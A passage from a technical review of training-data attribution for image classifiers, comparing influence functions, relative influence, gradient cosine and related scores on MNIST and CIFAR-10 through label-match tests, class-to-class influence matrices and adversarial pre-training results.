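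None of these figures falls below the usual 5% threshold. The averages over all misclassified scans are better evidence, and they show that the flipped scans tended to be more harmful. But many correctly labelled scans also had high harm scores, and the two groups overlapped much more than on MNIST. Jørgensen and colleagues suggest that the network may not have fully learned the complex structure of the X-rays, or that scores from the last layer alone are less reliable.

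### Three kinds of harmful image

The harmful images in these displays fall into three groups.

| Kind of harmful image | Is its own label correct? | Does it share the test image's true label? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookalike of another class | Yes | No | Gyoza harming a samosa |
| Mislabelled image | No | Usually not | A 9 labelled 4 harming a 9 |
| Atypical image of the same class | Yes | Yes | A malformed 0 harming a 0 |

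Lookalikes appear most often in the displays. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (Bacha and George, 2025) uses them to illustrate how a training image can oppose a prediction. Like the castle image that harmed a church prediction, these images are correctly labeled. Deleting gyoza images to protect samosa predictions would probably lower accuracy on gyoza.

A mislabelled image usually does more harm than a lookalike. A 9 labelled 4 still resembles other 9s, and the network's error on it is large as long as the network has not memorised the wrong label, so both factors of the last-layer score are large. This would explain why flipped 9s displaced all the genuine 4s from the ten most harmful images in the MNIST display. The same flipped 9 can help the prediction for a real 4, just as the cat labelled dog helped the prediction for a dog.

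Jørgensen and colleagues examined a test digit 4 that their MNIST network, trained without flipped labels, classified as a 2. They describe six of the ten most influential training images as harmful 2s that looked similar to the test digit, and three as helpful 4s.

Atypical images of the same class are the only group whose influence has the opposite sign from what their label predicts. They include the malformed 0s and the odd 7 that Koh and Liang found to harm another 7. When the score uses only a last layer with non-negative features, the plain dot product cannot produce this reversal. Neither can an inverse Hessian that keeps only the diagonal, because dividing each product of features by a positive number cannot make it negative. The reversal has to come from the off-diagonal entries or from lower layers.

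*Finding Influential Examples in Deep Learning Models* (Brinkman and Larsson Hörkén, 2018) gives a rough idea of how common atypical images are at either end of the ranking. Brinkman and Larsson Hörkén trained a small network on 5,500 MNIST digits and used its class scores to measure how far each training image lay from the centre of its class. For each of two test digits, they compared the 500 most distant images with the 500 most influential. The lists shared 261 images for one digit and 259 for the other, compared with about 45 expected by chance. The comparison does not separate atypical images from mislabelled ones, since both lie far from the centre of their labelled class.

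Mislabelled images can't always be told apart by eye from atypical images with correct labels. Zhu and Cangelosi ranked the original MNIST training images by self-influence and inspected the top 20. They judged 16 to be mislabelled or ambiguous, including two labelled 3 that look more like malformed 8s. These two are atypical but correctly labelled if the writers meant to write a 3, and mislabelled if the annotators made a mistake. The network's error is large in both cases. A lookalike that the network fits well has little influence on itself, so a search by self-influence would tend to miss it.

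One image in Koh and Liang's dog and fish data doesn't fit any of the three groups, because it shows both a dog and a fish. The Inception network gave the image's label a probability of 77%, compared with 90% for the next least certain training image, so its error was more than twice as large. Koh and Liang reversed the predictions for 16 of 30 test photographs of a single dog by making an invisible change to this image.

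### What a handful of pictures leaves open

The result can depend heavily on which test image researchers choose. Brinkman and Larsson Hörkén compared two test images of a 6 using the same network. For a correctly classified 6, most of the highly influential digits were 6s or 0s, and training images labelled 6 had higher influence than those of any other class. For a 6 that the network classified as a 2, influence hardly differed between classes, and the images at one end of the ranking came from several classes and were hard for a person to read. Their thesis is inconsistent about the sign of its scores, so it isn't clear whether that was the helpful or the harmful end. Depending on which 6 a paper displayed, readers could see a strong link between label and influence or almost none.

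Ranked pictures also don't show how large the effects are. In the same experiment, the influences on the misclassified 6 were more than a hundred times larger than those on the correctly classified one. The image ranked most helpful for a confident prediction may have barely changed that prediction.

Top-ranked images can look convincing even when the scores used to rank them are inaccurate. Brinkman and Larsson Hörkén also looked up the training images whose class scores were most similar to those of each 6. Many belonged to the predicted class, so they would have looked like a reasonable explanation. But among the 500 training images with the largest estimated influence, the correlation between this similarity and the measured effect of leaving an image out was only 0.20 for the correctly classified 6 and −0.11 for the other. For influence functions, the correlations were 0.81 and 0.74.

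Zhu and Cangelosi's scores were less accurate than their displays might suggest. They tested the scores by training models on 100 random halves of the training set, adding up the scores of the images in each half, and checking how well these totals ranked the models' actual outputs on a test image. The average rank correlation, where 1 is perfect, was 0.50 for MNIST and 0.43 for the dishes. These correlations are well above zero, but individual images could still be out of order, which could change the images shown in a display of the top few.

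Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, estimate influence by randomly varying a trained network's parameters and recording which training images' losses rise and fall with the test image's. On ImageNet, their method and a standard approximation of the influence function chose similar or identical training images, such as other terriers for a terrier. This agreement offers some reassurance, but the two methods are not independent. Kreer and colleagues prove that, to a first approximation, their score equals an influence function with a constant added to the Hessian. To choose which images to display, they also rescaled the scores to correlations so that images with highly variable losses would not dominate.

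Even an accurate ranking does not show which part of a training image mattered. To find out, Bacha and George calculated how a small change in each pixel of a training image affects the cosine similarity between its gradient and the test image's gradient. They used a ResNet-18 trained on photographs of everyday scenes, many with several labelled objects. One training photograph contained both a person and a dog. Its influence on a test image of a person came mainly from the region showing the person, and its influence on a test image of a dog came mainly from the region showing the dog. In a dataset with one label per photograph, the region that matters may not be the labelled object. The broccoli image that harmed the chameleon's classification might have done so through the broccoli's colour or texture, or through something in the background.

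## How often the top-ranked training image shares the label

Hanawa and colleagues' identical class test checks whether the top-ranked training image has the label the model predicted for the test image. They applied it to fourteen scores for ranking training images and counted matches over hundreds of test images, which avoids having to choose which ones to display. The match rate ranged from chance to nearly 100% on the same images, depending on the score.

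### The counts for MNIST and CIFAR-10

Hanawa and colleagues tested each model ten times. Each time, they trained it on a subset of about a tenth of the training set (5,500 MNIST digits or 5,000 CIFAR-10 photographs), drew 500 test images at random, and ranked all the training images in the subset for each test image. They had already trained the CIFAR-10 models on the whole training set, because accuracy dropped sharply without this step. The CIFAR-10 scores therefore cover only a tenth of the images those models were trained on.

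The models were logistic regression on the pixels, a small convolutional network with 12,000 parameters, and MobileNetV2, which has 2.2 million parameters. The table gives match rates in percent. It omits the influence function for MobileNetV2 because inverting the Hessian took too long.

| Score | MNIST, logistic regression | MNIST, small network | CIFAR-10, logistic regression | CIFAR-10, small network | CIFAR-10, MobileNetV2 |
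|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence function | 26 | 9 | 9 | 10 | – |
| Relative influence | 69 | 82 | 13 | 12 | – |
| Gradient dot product | 87 | 30 | 100 | 71 | 26 |
| Gradient cosine | 100 | 99 | 100 | 99 | 99 |
| Cosine of last-layer features | – | 99 | – | 78 | 100 |
| Cosine of pixels | 88 | 94 | 26 | 29 | 30 |
| *Model accuracy* | 92 | 98 | 35 | 72 | 89 |

The influence function did no better than chance (10%) on three of the four models. For the image models alone, the average match rates are about 14% for the influence function, 44% for relative influence, 63% for the gradient dot product and 99% for the gradient cosine. The averages in Hanawa and colleagues' main results are higher (37.2%, 77.9%, 70.1% and 99.6%, respectively) because they also include eight models for text and tables of numbers, some with only four classes. The gap is largest for relative influence, which matched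 about 95% of the time on text and tables but was barely above chance on CIFAR-10.

The gradient cosine's near-perfect rate follows largely from the algebra of the last layer and does not require a good classifier. Logistic regression on CIFAR-10 was right only 35% of the time, yet the top-ranked image's label matched the model's prediction in nearly every case. This implies that the top-ranked image shared the test image's true label only about 35% of the time.

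The rows for features and pixels show how often the labels match when a score doesn't use the training labels. With MobileNetV2's last-layer features, the nearest training image belonged to the predicted class for every test image. With the small network's features, this happened for 78% of test images. Pixel similarity, which doesn't use the classifier, reached 94% on MNIST. To detect scores that don't depend on the classifier, Hanawa and colleagues also compared each score's rankings for a trained and an untrained network. Pixel similarity gave identical rankings for both, while the gradient-based scores gave almost unrelated ones.

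For the gradient dot product, the match rate fell as model accuracy rose on both datasets. On CIFAR-10, the match rate was 100% at 35% accuracy, 71% at 72% accuracy, and 26% at 89% accuracy. The models also differ in other ways, so this doesn't prove that higher accuracy caused the drop. But it is consistent with the algebra, in which a few badly fitted images stand out more when the model fits the rest well.

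A stricter version of the test requires all ten top-ranked images to have the predicted label. The influence function passed on almost no test images for any of the four models. The gradient cosine still passed on 92% of test images for both CIFAR-10 networks.

### Cats and frogs under one label

Matching the label is a coarse requirement. If a model only has to tell animals from vehicles, a frog offered as the reason for calling a cat an animal has the right label, but many users would find it odd. For their identical subclass test, which covers this case, Hanawa and colleagues randomly assigned the original classes to two groups, trained a model to tell the groups apart, and checked whether the top-ranked training image came from the same original class as the test image. They used only test images that the model had put in the right group.

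| Score | MNIST, logistic regression | MNIST, small network | CIFAR-10, logistic regression | CIFAR-10, small network | CIFAR-10, MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence function | 39 | 12 | 8 | 6 | – |
| Relative influence | 87 | 70 | 9 | 15 | – |
| Gradient dot product | 48 | 42 | 21 | 24 | 20 |
| Gradient cosine | 98 | 97 | 39 | 43 | 54 |
| Cosine of last-layer features | – | 89 | – | 33 | 32 |
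| Cosine of features from all layers | – | 98 | – | 50 | 71 |

Over all the datasets, including text and tabular data, the averages are 30.9% for the influence function, 65.9% for relative influence, 40.3% for the gradient dot product and 75.3% for the gradient cosine.

Chance is again about 10%. If each group contains five classes, a score that always picks the right group but chooses randomly within it would reach 20%. The gradient dot product did little better than that on CIFAR-10, so its top-ranked image identified the group but gave almost no information about the original class. The gradient cosine did better but lost much of its advantage, because the residual part of the score cannot distinguish between two images in the same group.

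On MobileNetV2, features from all layers beat the gradient cosine by 17 percentage points, while last-layer features did poorly. Much of the difference between the original classes had apparently disappeared by the network's last layer but was still present in earlier ones.

Hanawa and colleagues acknowledge that if a model has learned to ignore the difference between cats and frogs, every score will fail because of the model. To check for this, they plotted the networks' features and found fairly clear clusters for the original classes on MNIST but only vague ones on CIFAR-10. The low subclass rates on CIFAR-10 may therefore come partly from the networks.

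### A few long gradients at the top of every ranking

Why would an influence score return the same rate as a random draw? Hanawa and colleagues trace the failure to a few training images with very large gradient norms. The gradient dot product and the influence function are both dot products between a vector v(t) for the test image and a vector v(z) for the training image. For the gradient dot product, these vectors are the gradients. For the influence function, they are the gradients multiplied by H^(−1/2), which divides the inverse Hessian evenly between the two. Either score can then be written as

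score = ‖v(t)‖ · ‖v(z)‖ · cos(v(t), v(z))

The length ‖v(t)‖ is the same for every training image, so the ranking depends on the training vector's length times its cosine with the test vector. Let s be a same-label image that ought to rank first, and o an outlier with another label. The outlier is certain to outrank s if

‖v(s)‖ < ‖v(o)‖ · cos(v(t), v(o))

A cosine is at most 1, so under this condition s would rank lower even if its vector pointed in the same direction as the test image's.

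Suppose the test image is a cat whose vector has length 1. A typical training cat has a vector of length 1 and a cosine of 0.9 with the test vector, so it scores 0.9. A badly fitted training truck has a cosine of only 0.05 but a vector of length 50, so it scores 2.5. The truck outranks every training image of length 1 whenever its cosine with the test vector exceeds 0.02, which corresponds to an angle of just under 89°. When the truck's cosine is negative, it drops to the bottom of the ranking, and another outlier pointing the other way can take first place. A handful of such images can top the rankings for test images of all ten classes, and each shares its label with only about a tenth of those test images.

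This is close to what Hanawa and colleagues saw in the small CIFAR-10 network. Few training images had very long gradients, but the influence function's top-ranked images all came from those few, and the same ones repeatedly ranked first for test images of different classes. The cosine had almost no effect on which image ranked first.

In *RelatIF*, Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite (2020) identified the most helpful training image for each of 10,000 test images and counted how many different training images were selected. For a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, there were 2,279, and the network assigned their labels an average probability of only 43%. For logistic regression on MNIST, there were 2,704, with an average probability of 17%.

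The overlap is large but far from total. Each top-ranked CIFAR-10 image ranked first for between four and five test images on average. A training example with a long gradient can still share the test example's label. Barshan and colleagues looked up the most helpful training names for the Russian surname "Vasyukov", and the influence function returned only Russian names, all of which the network had misclassified as Japanese. Badly fitted examples rank first because their gradients are long, but whether their labels differ from the test example's depends on their cosines.

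### What dividing by the length removes

The influence function finds the training image whose weight has the largest effect on the test loss. RelatIF, Barshan and colleagues' method behind the relative influence score, instead finds the image with the largest effect on the test loss for a fixed amount of change to the model as a whole.

Changing the weight of z by ε changes the test loss by ε times its influence, and moves the parameters by a distance of ε·‖H⁻¹∇L(z)‖. If the parameters may move by at most δ, the largest allowed ε is δ/‖H⁻¹∇L(z)‖. The largest possible effect on the test loss is therefore proportional to

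influence(z, t) / ‖H⁻¹∇L(z)‖

A second version, which Hanawa and colleagues tested, limits the expected change in the model's losses instead of the change in its parameters. It divides the score by the square root of the image's self-influence. This amounts to the cosine between v(t) and v(z), so the length of the outlier's vector cancels. In the example above, the cat now scores 0.9 and the truck 0.05.

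In Barshan and colleagues' tests on both datasets, relative influence ranked more than 8,200 different training images first across the 10,000 test images, with average probabilities of 92% to 94%. On CIFAR-10, these top-ranked images overlapped by less than 6% with the nearest neighbours in pixel similarity.

Dividing by the length also removes the size of the effect, so relative influence no longer estimates how much deleting an image would change the loss. In the example, deleting the truck would raise the loss on the test cat almost three times as much as deleting the training cat, but relative influence gives the training cat a much higher score. The gradient cosine has the same limitation.

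Barshan and colleagues measured how much this matters using logistic regression on MNIST. For each of 100 test digits, they deleted the training digit that each method ranked most helpful and retrained the model.

| Method that chose the deleted digit | Rise in the test digit's loss | Combined change in training losses |
|---|---|---|
| Influence function | 0.0106 | 0.879 |
| Relative influence, parameter version | 0.0084 | 0.080 |
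| Relative influence, loss version | 0.0086 | 0.068 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.0048 | 0.044 |

For this model, the images selected by relative influence had about a fifth less effect on the test digit, though with standard errors between 0.0023 and 0.0028 that difference could be chance. They changed the losses on the rest of the training set less than a tenth as much.

On CIFAR-10, however, normalising the influence function barely helped. Hanawa and colleagues' match rate for the small network rose only from 10% to 12%. The normalised score ignores vector length, so long vectors cannot explain the low rate. The failure looks even stranger beside their results for the Fisher kernel, a score that replaces the Hessian with the Fisher information matrix, an average of products of gradients. When normalised, the Fisher kernel matched 93% of the time for the same network and 99% for logistic regression,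 where relative influence matched only 13%.

In logistic regression, the two matrices are identical if the Fisher matrix averages over labels using the model's predicted probabilities. The gap must therefore come from how Hanawa and colleagues estimated or inverted them. They may have built the Fisher matrix from the true labels, which would make it a different matrix, or inverted one of the matrices inaccurately. Barshan and colleagues found similar examples with both matrices. The 13% is weak evidence about CIFAR-10 classifiers until someone explains this gap.

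### The tests repeated on other networks

*DualView* (Yolcu, Wiegand and colleagues, 2024) repeated both class tests with 4,000 test images, using a small convolutional network for MNIST and a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10. It computed the influence function for the last layer only. It also added two tests in which the right answer doesn't depend on matching classes.

In the wrong-label test, some training labels were changed at random, and the training images were ranked by the total size of their scores over the whole test set. A ranking that puts all the changed images at the top gets 100, and a random ranking gets 50. In the marked-image test, the same mark was added to some training images of one class, so that the network learned to associate the mark with that class. The mark was then added to test images of other classes. For each of these that the network now assigned to the marked class,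 the test checked whether the top-ranked training image carried the mark.

| Dataset and score | Identical class | Identical subclass | Wrong labels | Marked images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, influence function | 10.7 | 9.6 | 99.1 | 0 |
| MNIST, gradient similarity | 97.9 | 96.8 | 10.8 | 94.7 |
| MNIST, representer points | 76.3 | 30.0 | 49.9 | 100 |
| MNIST, DualView | 97.9 | 66.3 | 70.9 | 75.8 |
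| CIFAR-10, influence function | 83.5 | 48.0 | 90.7 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10, gradient similarity | 86.8 | 84.1 | 27.6 | 50.0 |
| CIFAR-10, representer points | 61.4 | 35.8 | 53.2 | 59.7 |
| CIFAR-10, DualView | 86.8 | 48.6 | 82.6 | 43.0 |
| *Chance* | 10 | 10 | 50 | 3 |

Gradient similarity here compares the gradients of class scores instead of losses and divides the result by the length of the training image's gradient. DualView, Yolcu and colleagues' own method, refits the last layer as a support vector machine, so only training images near a class boundary or on the wrong side of it receive a score.

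The MNIST result confirms Hanawa and colleagues' finding that the influence function matches at chance, but the CIFAR-10 rate of 83.5% is far above the 10% expected by chance. That rate is probably close to the highest possible in this experiment. With ReLU features, DualView can give positive scores only to images with the label it is explaining, so it should match the predicted class every time. Yet its reported rates are 97.9% and 86.8%, exactly the same as those of gradient similarity. This would make sense if Yolcu and colleagues had counted matches with the true label, because a method that always ranks an image of the predicted class first would then match exactly as often as the network is right.

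Yolcu and colleagues suspect that the influence function did badly on MNIST because the last layer of that network has far fewer parameters. They did not test this, and it can't be the whole explanation. Hanawa and colleagues' logistic regression for CIFAR-10 has about 31,000 parameters in its only layer, yet the top-ranked training image shared the test image's label just 9% of the time.

The wrong-label test nearly reverses the order of the methods. The influence function found almost all the changed labels early, whereas gradient similarity did much worse than chance, placing the mislabelled images near the end of the list. A cat labelled as a truck has features unlike those of real trucks, so it has low similarity to test images that the network classifies as trucks. The influence function benefits here from the same long gradients that worsened its results in the class tests. Summing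 the sizes of the scores also favours long gradients, so this test favours the influence function as much as the identical class test favours the cosine.

The zeros for marked images look like the worst failure in the table, since the mark is known to have caused those predictions. But about 3% of the training images carried it. Deleting one of well over a thousand marked images would hardly weaken the association, so a correct estimate of the effect of deleting a single image could rank all of them low. Someone trying to find out why the network had gone wrong would still learn nothing from the ranking. (The CIFAR-10 figures for this test also rest on only 72 test images, because that network mostly resisted the mark.)

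### Scores that match by design

A score can have a high match rate and still give almost no information about the individual test image. Sui, Wu and Sanner (2021), in *Representer Point Selection via Local Jacobian Expansion for Post-hoc Classifier Explanation*, found this with representer points, a method that requires an L2 penalty (a penalty on squared weights). For four different CIFAR-10 test images with the same predicted class, the method returned the same three training images in the same order.

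Sui and colleagues show that the training image's part of each representer term, its residual times its features, largely determines the ranking. Test images with the same predicted class have similar features, and the small differences between them seldom change the order, so the method in effect produces one ranking per class. They also found that varying the strength of the penalty between 0.00001 and 0.1 changed which training image came first for the same test image.

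A method that showed the same cat for every image classified as a cat would score 100% on the identical class test. It would do badly on the subclass test, where representer points scored only 30.0% and 35.8% in Yolcu and colleagues' experiment. Sui and colleagues' replacement uses the inverse Hessian, which reduces the weight of training images with large errors. The rankings for the four test images then differed, although two still had the same image in first place.

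The Nadaraya-Watson head also ties influence to the label, but by changing the classifier rather than the score. *A Flexible Nadaraya-Watson Head Can Offer Explainable and Calibrated Classification* (Wang and Sabuncu, 2022) replaces a network's last layer with a weighted vote. The network computes features for the test image and for a support set, which can be the whole training set. Each support image votes for its own label, with a weight that falls exponentially with its distance from the test image in feature space. The weights add up to 1, so the probability of a class is the total weight of the support images with that label.

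One can calculate the exact effect of deleting a support image. Suppose the correct class has a probability of 0.6 and one support image has a weight of 0.1. If that image has the correct label, deleting it leaves the correct class with 0.5 of the remaining 0.9, so the probability falls to 0.56 and the loss rises by 0.08. If it has another label, the correct class still has 0.6 of the remaining 0.9, so the probability rises to 0.67 and the loss falls by 0.11. A support image can therefore help the prediction only if it has the correct label, and can only harm it otherwise. With ResNet-18 features on CIFAR-100, this classifier was only slightly less accurate than an ordinary last layer, with an error rate of 27.6% compared with 26.9%.

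The guarantee applies only to the vote. Deleting an image from the support set doesn't change the features, which still include whatever the network learned from it during training, so this influence is not the effect of training without that image.

Wang and Sabuncu also ranked support images by distance alone, which does not guarantee a matching label, and counted how many of the ten nearest shared the test image's true label. The share was higher than for an ordinary network with the same type of feature extractor, because training the weighted vote pulls images of the same class together. When a test image is misclassified, the nearest support images can be the most harmful ones. For one misclassified Barbeton daisy, the nearest images were sunflowers of a similar shape and colour, which were the most harmful because they had the most weight in the wrong prediction. The most helpful images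 were daisies of other colours.

### Is a low match rate a fault?

Hanawa and colleagues distinguish between faithful explanations, which reflect how the model reached its prediction, and plausible ones, which users find convincing. They offer the two class tests as minimum requirements for plausibility only. They argue that a mismatched example looks like an error even if the prediction is right, and that people tend to stop using an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. They did not test the explanations on users. Barshan and colleagues decline to say whether influence or relative influence is better overall, since someone cleaning a dataset may want to see the outliers. They suggest a large user study.

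A low match rate is a fault in a score used to find similar images to show users. The same score may still correctly estimate the effect of deleting an image, as with the dog images that did help the model classify a fish.

Later work has sometimes treated matching labels as evidence of accurate attribution. *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization* (2025) extends the identical class test to language models and uses the match rate to measure accuracy. When the labels were "safe" and "unsafe", GTE-Small, a general-purpose model for comparing texts, had a higher match rate than both AirRep, the paper's own method, and LoGra, which uses gradients. GTE-Small scores texts without using the language model it is meant to explain, just as pixel similarity can pass the test on MNIST without using a classifier. For image models, Zhu and Cangelosi interpret shared classes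 among the top images as a sign that influence functions recover "intra-class consistency", although the functions' rankings agreed only moderately with retrained models.

A low match rate may also misrepresent the model. The best case for trusting one is logistic regression on MNIST, where Hanawa and colleagues found a match rate of 26%. When Barshan and colleagues retrained the same kind of model, deleting the examples chosen by the influence function raised the test loss at least as much as deleting those chosen by any other method tested. The retraining results don't separate same-label from different-label digits, so they can't show that the mismatched digits had large effects. But they do rule out the possibility that the influence function was returning irrelevant outliers.

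The case is much weaker for CIFAR-10. The influence function's match rate was 10% in one study and 83.5% in the other, but the studies used different networks and layers, and the Fisher kernel's results raise doubts about the calculation behind the lower figure. Logistic regression is the obvious model to test, because retraining it takes little compute. Deleting a few hundred top-ranked photographs one at a time, and retraining after each deletion, would show whether the 9% reflects the model or a faulty inverse.

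## How the pattern differs between classes and between models

A match rate of 60% over ten classes could mean 60% in every class, or nearly 100% for ships and 20% for cats. Researchers can average the influence scores by class and arrange the averages in a matrix to look for such differences.

### Reading a class-to-class matrix

Each row of the matrix stands for a class of test images and each column for a class of training images. A cell holds the average influence of the column's images on the row's images. The diagonal cells show same-label influence, and the others show different-label influence. A positive value means the training class helps the test class on average.

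Here is a made-up example. A network often confuses cats with dogs, sometimes confuses dogs with horses, and never confuses cats with horses. The average residuals, in the order cat, dog, horse, are (−0.10, 0.10, 0) for cats, (0.10, −0.15, 0.05) for dogs and (0, 0.05, −0.05) for horses. The residual factor of the gradient dot product then gives this matrix, in thousandths:

| Test class | Training cats | Training dogs | Training horses |
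|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | +20 | −25 | +5 |
| Dog | −25 | +35 | −10 |
| Horse | +5 | −10 | +5 |

The diagonal cells are all positive, but the cell for dogs is seven times as large as the cell for horses only because the network fits dogs worse. A large diagonal cell may therefore mean that the network makes large errors on a class, not that the images in that class resemble each other. The average dog training image harms the network's prediction on a cat image more than the average cat training image helps it. Horse training images help with cats, even though the network never confuses the two classes, because it partly mistakes both for dogs.

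Every row adds up to zero, and this is not a quirk of the example. At the best parameters the training gradients cancel, so the influences of all training images on any one test image cancel too, with or without the inverse Hessian. In a balanced set of ten classes, the nine off-diagonal cells in a row must average minus one ninth of the diagonal cell. A slightly negative cell is therefore the default for any two classes. Only a strongly negative or a positive cell says something about the particular pair. (Early stopping and penalties on the weights make the total only roughly zero.)

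The matrix is also symmetric if the training and test images are similar, because swapping the two images doesn't change the product. *Empirical influence functions to understand the logic of fine-tuning* (2024) found this symmetry by actually training on single images. It started from a network trained on Fashion-MNIST clothes, fine-tuned it on one MNIST digit at a time, and recorded the effect on other digits. Learning a digit made the network much more likely to classify other examples of that digit correctly, which produced blocks along the diagonal. The 2s and 9s also influenced each other, which the paper attributes to their similar shapes.

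Researchers would learn very little from comparing single images instead of class averages. *A Model-free Closeness-of-influence Test for Features in Supervised Learning* (2023) used the results of 310,000 models trained on random halves of CIFAR-10. For each pair of classes, it drew one training image from each class and tested whether the two images had different effects on a photograph of a dog. It found only three significant differences. Averaging over thousands of images reduces noise, unless a few images dominate the average. Nguyen and colleagues attribute most of the noise in their averages to a few reference examples with very large gradients.

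### Cats and dogs, automobiles and trucks

*Class Interference of Deep Neural Networks* (Diao, Yao and Jiang, 2022) measured which CIFAR-10 classes networks confuse and found that they confuse cats and dogs most. The table gives the percentage of each class's test images that four networks classified correctly.

| Class | VGG19 | ResNet-18 | GoogLeNet | DLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 86.7 | 89.9 | 89.3 | 90.1 |
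| Dog | 90.0 | 91.5 | 92.4 | 93.2 |
| Automobile | 96.1 | 98.6 | 97.4 | 97.7 |
| Truck | 96.4 | 95.8 | 96.7 | 97.1 |
| Horse | 96.0 | 96.7 | 95.7 | 97.8 |
| Ship | 96.5 | 96.5 | 96.6 | 97.1 |

They then tested how learning one class affects another. They averaged the gradients of a class's images, moved the parameters of a trained VGG19 against that average, and recorded the loss on each class. For a small step, the change in another class's loss is proportional to the pair's off-diagonal cell when the score is the gradient dot product.

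The loss on cats rose most when the step lowered the loss on dogs, so the dog-to-cat cell is probably negative. Lowering the loss on automobiles likewise raised the loss on trucks. The effect of trucks on automobiles was less clear, because the loss on automobiles rose whether the step raised or lowered the loss on trucks, as long as the parameters also moved in a direction that made the model worse on automobiles.

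A dot product is the same in both directions, so harm in only one direction means the steps must have been too large for the simple formula. In another VGG19, trained with a constant learning rate, even a small step for cats could reduce training accuracy to 10%. These experiments support the signs of the values in two cells, but they can't establish how large those values are.

Diao and colleagues also noticed that during training the network sometimes mistook dogs for horses but almost never mistook cats for horses. They concluded that horses help the network tell cats from dogs. The made-up matrix shows how that could work, but they did not measure the influence of horses on cats.

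Label-match rates for individual classes are hard to find. Hanawa and colleagues and Yolcu and colleagues each report one rate for all ten CIFAR-10 classes combined. There is even less on harmful training examples, mostly displays of a few images.

For some scores, though not the influence function, the network's accuracy on a class gives a good estimate of that class's match rate. The gradient cosine's match rate with the true label roughly equals the network's accuracy, so for the ResNet-18 in the table it would be about 90% for cats and 99% for automobiles.

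Comparing single test images doesn't show whether the pattern differs between classes either. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020) used a ResNet-18 to find the five most influential training images for each of two CIFAR-10 test images. For an airplane, all five were labeled airplane, but for a bird, only three were labeled bird. This difference may not be due to the classes, since two test images of the same digit differed even more in Brinkman and Larsson Hörkén's experiment.

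The best signed measurements for whole classes come from a different problem, transfer learning. In *A Data-Based Perspective on Transfer Learning*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) pre-trained 7,540 models on random subsets of ImageNet's classes and adapted each one to CIFAR-10. They then compared the probability of the correct CIFAR-10 class between models pre-trained with and without a given ImageNet class.

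Ostriches and bustards were among the most helpful classes for birds. Training on ostriches must have produced features that also suit other birds. The last-layer label effect can't explain their helpfulness, because the networks kept their features but had to learn new class scores for CIFAR-10. Related classes can therefore help each other even without a shared label in the last layer.

A class that helps on average can still harm predictions on individual images. "Sorrel horse" was one of the most helpful ImageNet classes for CIFAR-10 as a whole, but it strongly harmed predictions on one photograph of a dog, which the models often misclassified as a horse. When Jain and colleagues removed sorrel horses from pre-training, the models classified the photograph correctly more often. Other classes, such as bookshops and jigsaw puzzles, were harmful overall. Removing the most harmful classes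 raised CIFAR-10 accuracy from 81.2% to 83.6%.

### Normal and adversarial pre-training

The match rate can also differ a lot between two networks with the same architecture and the same fine-tuning images. *Adversarially-Trained Deep Nets Transfer Better* (Utrera, Kravitz and colleagues, 2020) compared a normal network with an adversarially trained one. Adversarial training makes a small change to each training image, chosen to raise the loss as much as possible, and trains the network on the changed image. This makes the network harder to fool with tiny changes to the pixels.

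Both networks were ResNet-50s pre-trained on ImageNet. Utrera and colleagues used ordinary training to fine-tune the last three blocks of each (nine convolutional layers) and a new last layer on the same 3,200 CIFAR-10 images. They then used the influence function to rank these images for each CIFAR-10 test image.

| Measure, in percent | Normal pre-training | Adversarial pre-training | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
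| Top image has the test image's label | 55.1 | 78.6 | 10 |
| At least three of the top five do | 53.8 | 77.3 | 0.9 |
| Average accuracy with 3,200 images | 83.8 | 87.6 | 10 |

Both match rates lie between the 10% and the 83.5% that the earlier studies found for influence functions on CIFAR-10. If each of the top five images matched independently 78.6% of the time, at least three would match for 93% of test images, but the actual figure is 77.3%. Either the lower-ranked images match less often, or the matches cluster, so that almost all five match for some test images and almost none for others. Clustering by class would produce this pattern, but so would a few odd training images that rank high for the same test images.

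Utrera and colleagues also drew a heat map of every training image's influence on every test image, sorted by label. Dark blocks along the diagonal represent strong same-label influence. The blocks were darker and better defined for the adversarially trained network, though Utrera and colleagues call its advantage slight. They don't give separate figures for individual classes.

The results for individual classes show one random test image per class. For a blue car, the adversarially trained network's most influential training image was a similar blue car, while the normal network's was a red truck. For an orange truck, the most influential image was a truck in both networks, but it was orange only for the adversarially trained one.

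The red truck is hard to interpret because Utrera and colleagues don't say whether they ranked images by helpfulness or by the absolute size of the score. In their formula, helpful images score below zero. If they used absolute size, the truck may have come first because it did the most harm, as one would expect of an image from an easily confused class. The match rates would then cover both helpful and harmful images.

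The Hessian calculation also has problems. The three retrained blocks have about 15 million parameters, far too many for the full matrix decomposition that Utrera and colleagues describe, so they probably used only the last layer. They kept every direction with a curvature above 10⁻²⁰, which is far below the rounding error of ordinary computer arithmetic, so directions with no real curvature could have received enormous weight.

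### Does the gap show human-like representations?

Utrera and colleagues conclude that adversarial training gives a network representations that capture more of the meaning people see in images. On this view, the network learns a class as people do, by linking it to similar examples. Two less interesting explanations need to be ruled out before this conclusion is accepted.

One possible explanation is the difference in accuracy. Utrera and colleagues dismiss it because the accuracy gap was only about five points (3.8 by their own averages). Even if every extra correct prediction turned a mismatch into a match, five points would explain only about a fifth of the 23.5-point gap in matches. That is a good argument against a direct effect, but the more accurate network may also have better features for the images that both networks classify correctly.

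Comparing two of the existing models would be a cleaner test because their accuracies are almost equal. The adversarially pre-trained network reached an average accuracy of 83.76% with 1,600 fine-tuning images, and the normal network reached 83.77% with 3,200. The comparison would require ranking the same set of candidate images for both networks.

The other explanation is that the two networks' gradient norms are spread differently, which the paper does not rule out. As the earlier match counts showed, a few training images with large gradients can top the influence ranking for many test images. Suppose these outliers match the test label 10% of the time and other top-ranked images match it 90% of the time. If outliers ranked first for 44% of test images in the normal network and 14% in the other, the match rates would be almost exactly 55.1% and 78.6%, even if the two networks represented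 cats and trucks equally well.

The heat maps differ only slightly, which fits this explanation. They include all the training images, and the gap is large only for the extreme ones, which determine the match rate. The similar-looking pictures don't settle whether it is right, because an outlier would usually look unlike the test image too. A simple check would be to divide the scores by the length of the gradients, or to count how many different training images ever rank first, but Utrera and colleagues report neither.

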